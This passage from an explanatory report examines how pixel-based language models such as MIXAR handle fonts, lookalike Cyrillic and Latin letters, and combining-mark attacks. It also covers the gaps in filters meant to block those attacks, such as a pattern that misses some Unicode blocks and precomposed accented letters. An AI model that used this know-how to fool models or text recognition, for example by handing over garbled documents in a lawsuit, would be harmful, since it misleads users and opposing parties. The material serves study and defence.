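| MIXAR, 477M parameters | 32 × 32 | 72.4 |

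The model with small patches did better than a model of about the same size with large ones. Hu and colleagues blame the 116M model's low scores on the loss of fine strokes, even with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. But the 477M model received the same pictures and scored about 21 points higher, so the pictures must have contained much of the necessary information. Recognising a sentence's topic is also a lenient test, because a model can miss several characters and still succeed. Copying a name correctly would depend much more on resolution.

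MIXAR's renderer makes some ordinary characters identical. It cuts off the parts of letters that extend below the line, which leaves q and g with exactly the same pixels. The characters 0 and o are also identical. The model would therefore receive the same picture for "quilt" and "guilt", which a tokenizer can distinguish. Hu and colleagues treat such pairs as equal when they score the model's output.

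Changing the font alters every letter at once. Hu and colleagues tested MIXAR on the bAbI questions in two fonts it had not seen in training, and its performance dropped sharply. They suspect the drop came from training with essentially one font for each script, and they compare the change to a lookalike attack on every letter of the prompt. In their attack test, replacing only half the letters brought MIXAR's accuracy close to zero.

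Rust and colleagues fine-tuned and tested PIXEL in a font that replaces each letter with a picture of an object or animal, and it adapted surprisingly well to grammatical labelling and sentiment classification. Fine-tuning let PIXEL learn what the new shapes stood for. MIXAR had no such opportunity, so the results don't show that PIXEL is more flexible. Learning a new font from labelled examples, as PIXEL did, is much easier than understanding one the model has never been trained on.

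### What shape cannot settle

Rendering text as an image loses some distinctions, even when the image is perfect. The Russian "сор" and the English "cop" can look identical, although a tokenizer receives different code points for them. A pixel model, like a text-recognition program, needs the neighbouring words to tell them apart.

Phonetic respellings such as "nite" pose the opposite problem because they change the picture but keep the meaning. Rendering a word doesn't show how it sounds, so a pixel model, like a token model, has to learn the connection between the spellings from text in which people use both.

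In program code, ignoring an invisible difference can be a mistake. Suppose a Python program sets a variable named with a Latin a to 1, then sets another named with a Cyrillic а to 2. Printing the first variable gives 1. The picture seems to show one variable changing from 1 to 2, so a model that reads only the picture would expect 2. Tabs and spaces can also look alike, although mixing them can stop a Python program from running.

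Web addresses raise the same issue, because an address with a Cyrillic а can lead to a different website from the one with a Latin a. A model that receives identical pictures of the two addresses isn't confused by the lookalike letter, but it also can't warn the user. A token model receives different input for each address, though it still has to recognise the difference as suspicious.

A program that renders text still has the original code points, so it can look for words that mix alphabets and pass a warning to the model along with the picture. This isn't possible with a photograph or a scan, which contains no code points.

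Passwords and serial numbers also need exact copying, and a model that guesses from context can get them wrong in ways that don't look like errors. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) found signs of such guessing in ancient Greek and Arabic text. Vision-language models' misreadings were more likely to be real words than those of conventional recognition programs. In Arabic, the odds were 1.53 times as high as for one conventional program and 2.85 times as high as for another. In Greek, the ratios were 1.38 and 1.81. A proofreader can easily overlook these errors, and a spelling checker will accept them.

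### Filters and broader training

Boucher and colleagues recommend defending against their attack by deleting combining marks before rendering. This should stop the attack completely, because its search could add only combining marks. But their pattern for finding these marks covers only the main Unicode block for them, and there are several others. It also misses accented letters that have a single code point, such as ạ (U+1EA1). A more thorough filter would first split these into a letter and a mark, then delete the mark.

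Such a filter removes accents, so it harms languages that rely on them. The Vietnamese "dạy", for example, would become "day". A developer could limit the filter to English, where it would do little damage.

Filtering also requires digital text, because it works by deleting code points, and a printed page has none. Boucher and colleagues point out that the marks survive printing. In a lawsuit, one side could hand over paper documents that people can read but that text recognition garbles when the other side scans them, which would make them hard to search.

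Where filtering is impossible or too harmful, they suggest training the recognition model or the pixel model on altered text. They didn't test this, and they warn that a model that learns to ignore small visual changes may also ignore some that matter, or read characters that people can no longer make out. In the extreme case, a model that no longer distinguishes "dạy" from "day" might also confuse "bay" with "day".

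Training on many fonts is the obvious remedy for unfamiliar ones. SeeTok's stable scores in Arial and Georgia provide some indirect support, but SeeTok differs from MIXAR in size, design and training data, and its image encoder's training data probably already included these two common fonts. A cleaner test would train the same pixel model once with a single font and once with many, then compare the two versions on fonts absent from both training sets. The studies of MIXAR and SeeTok don't include this comparison.
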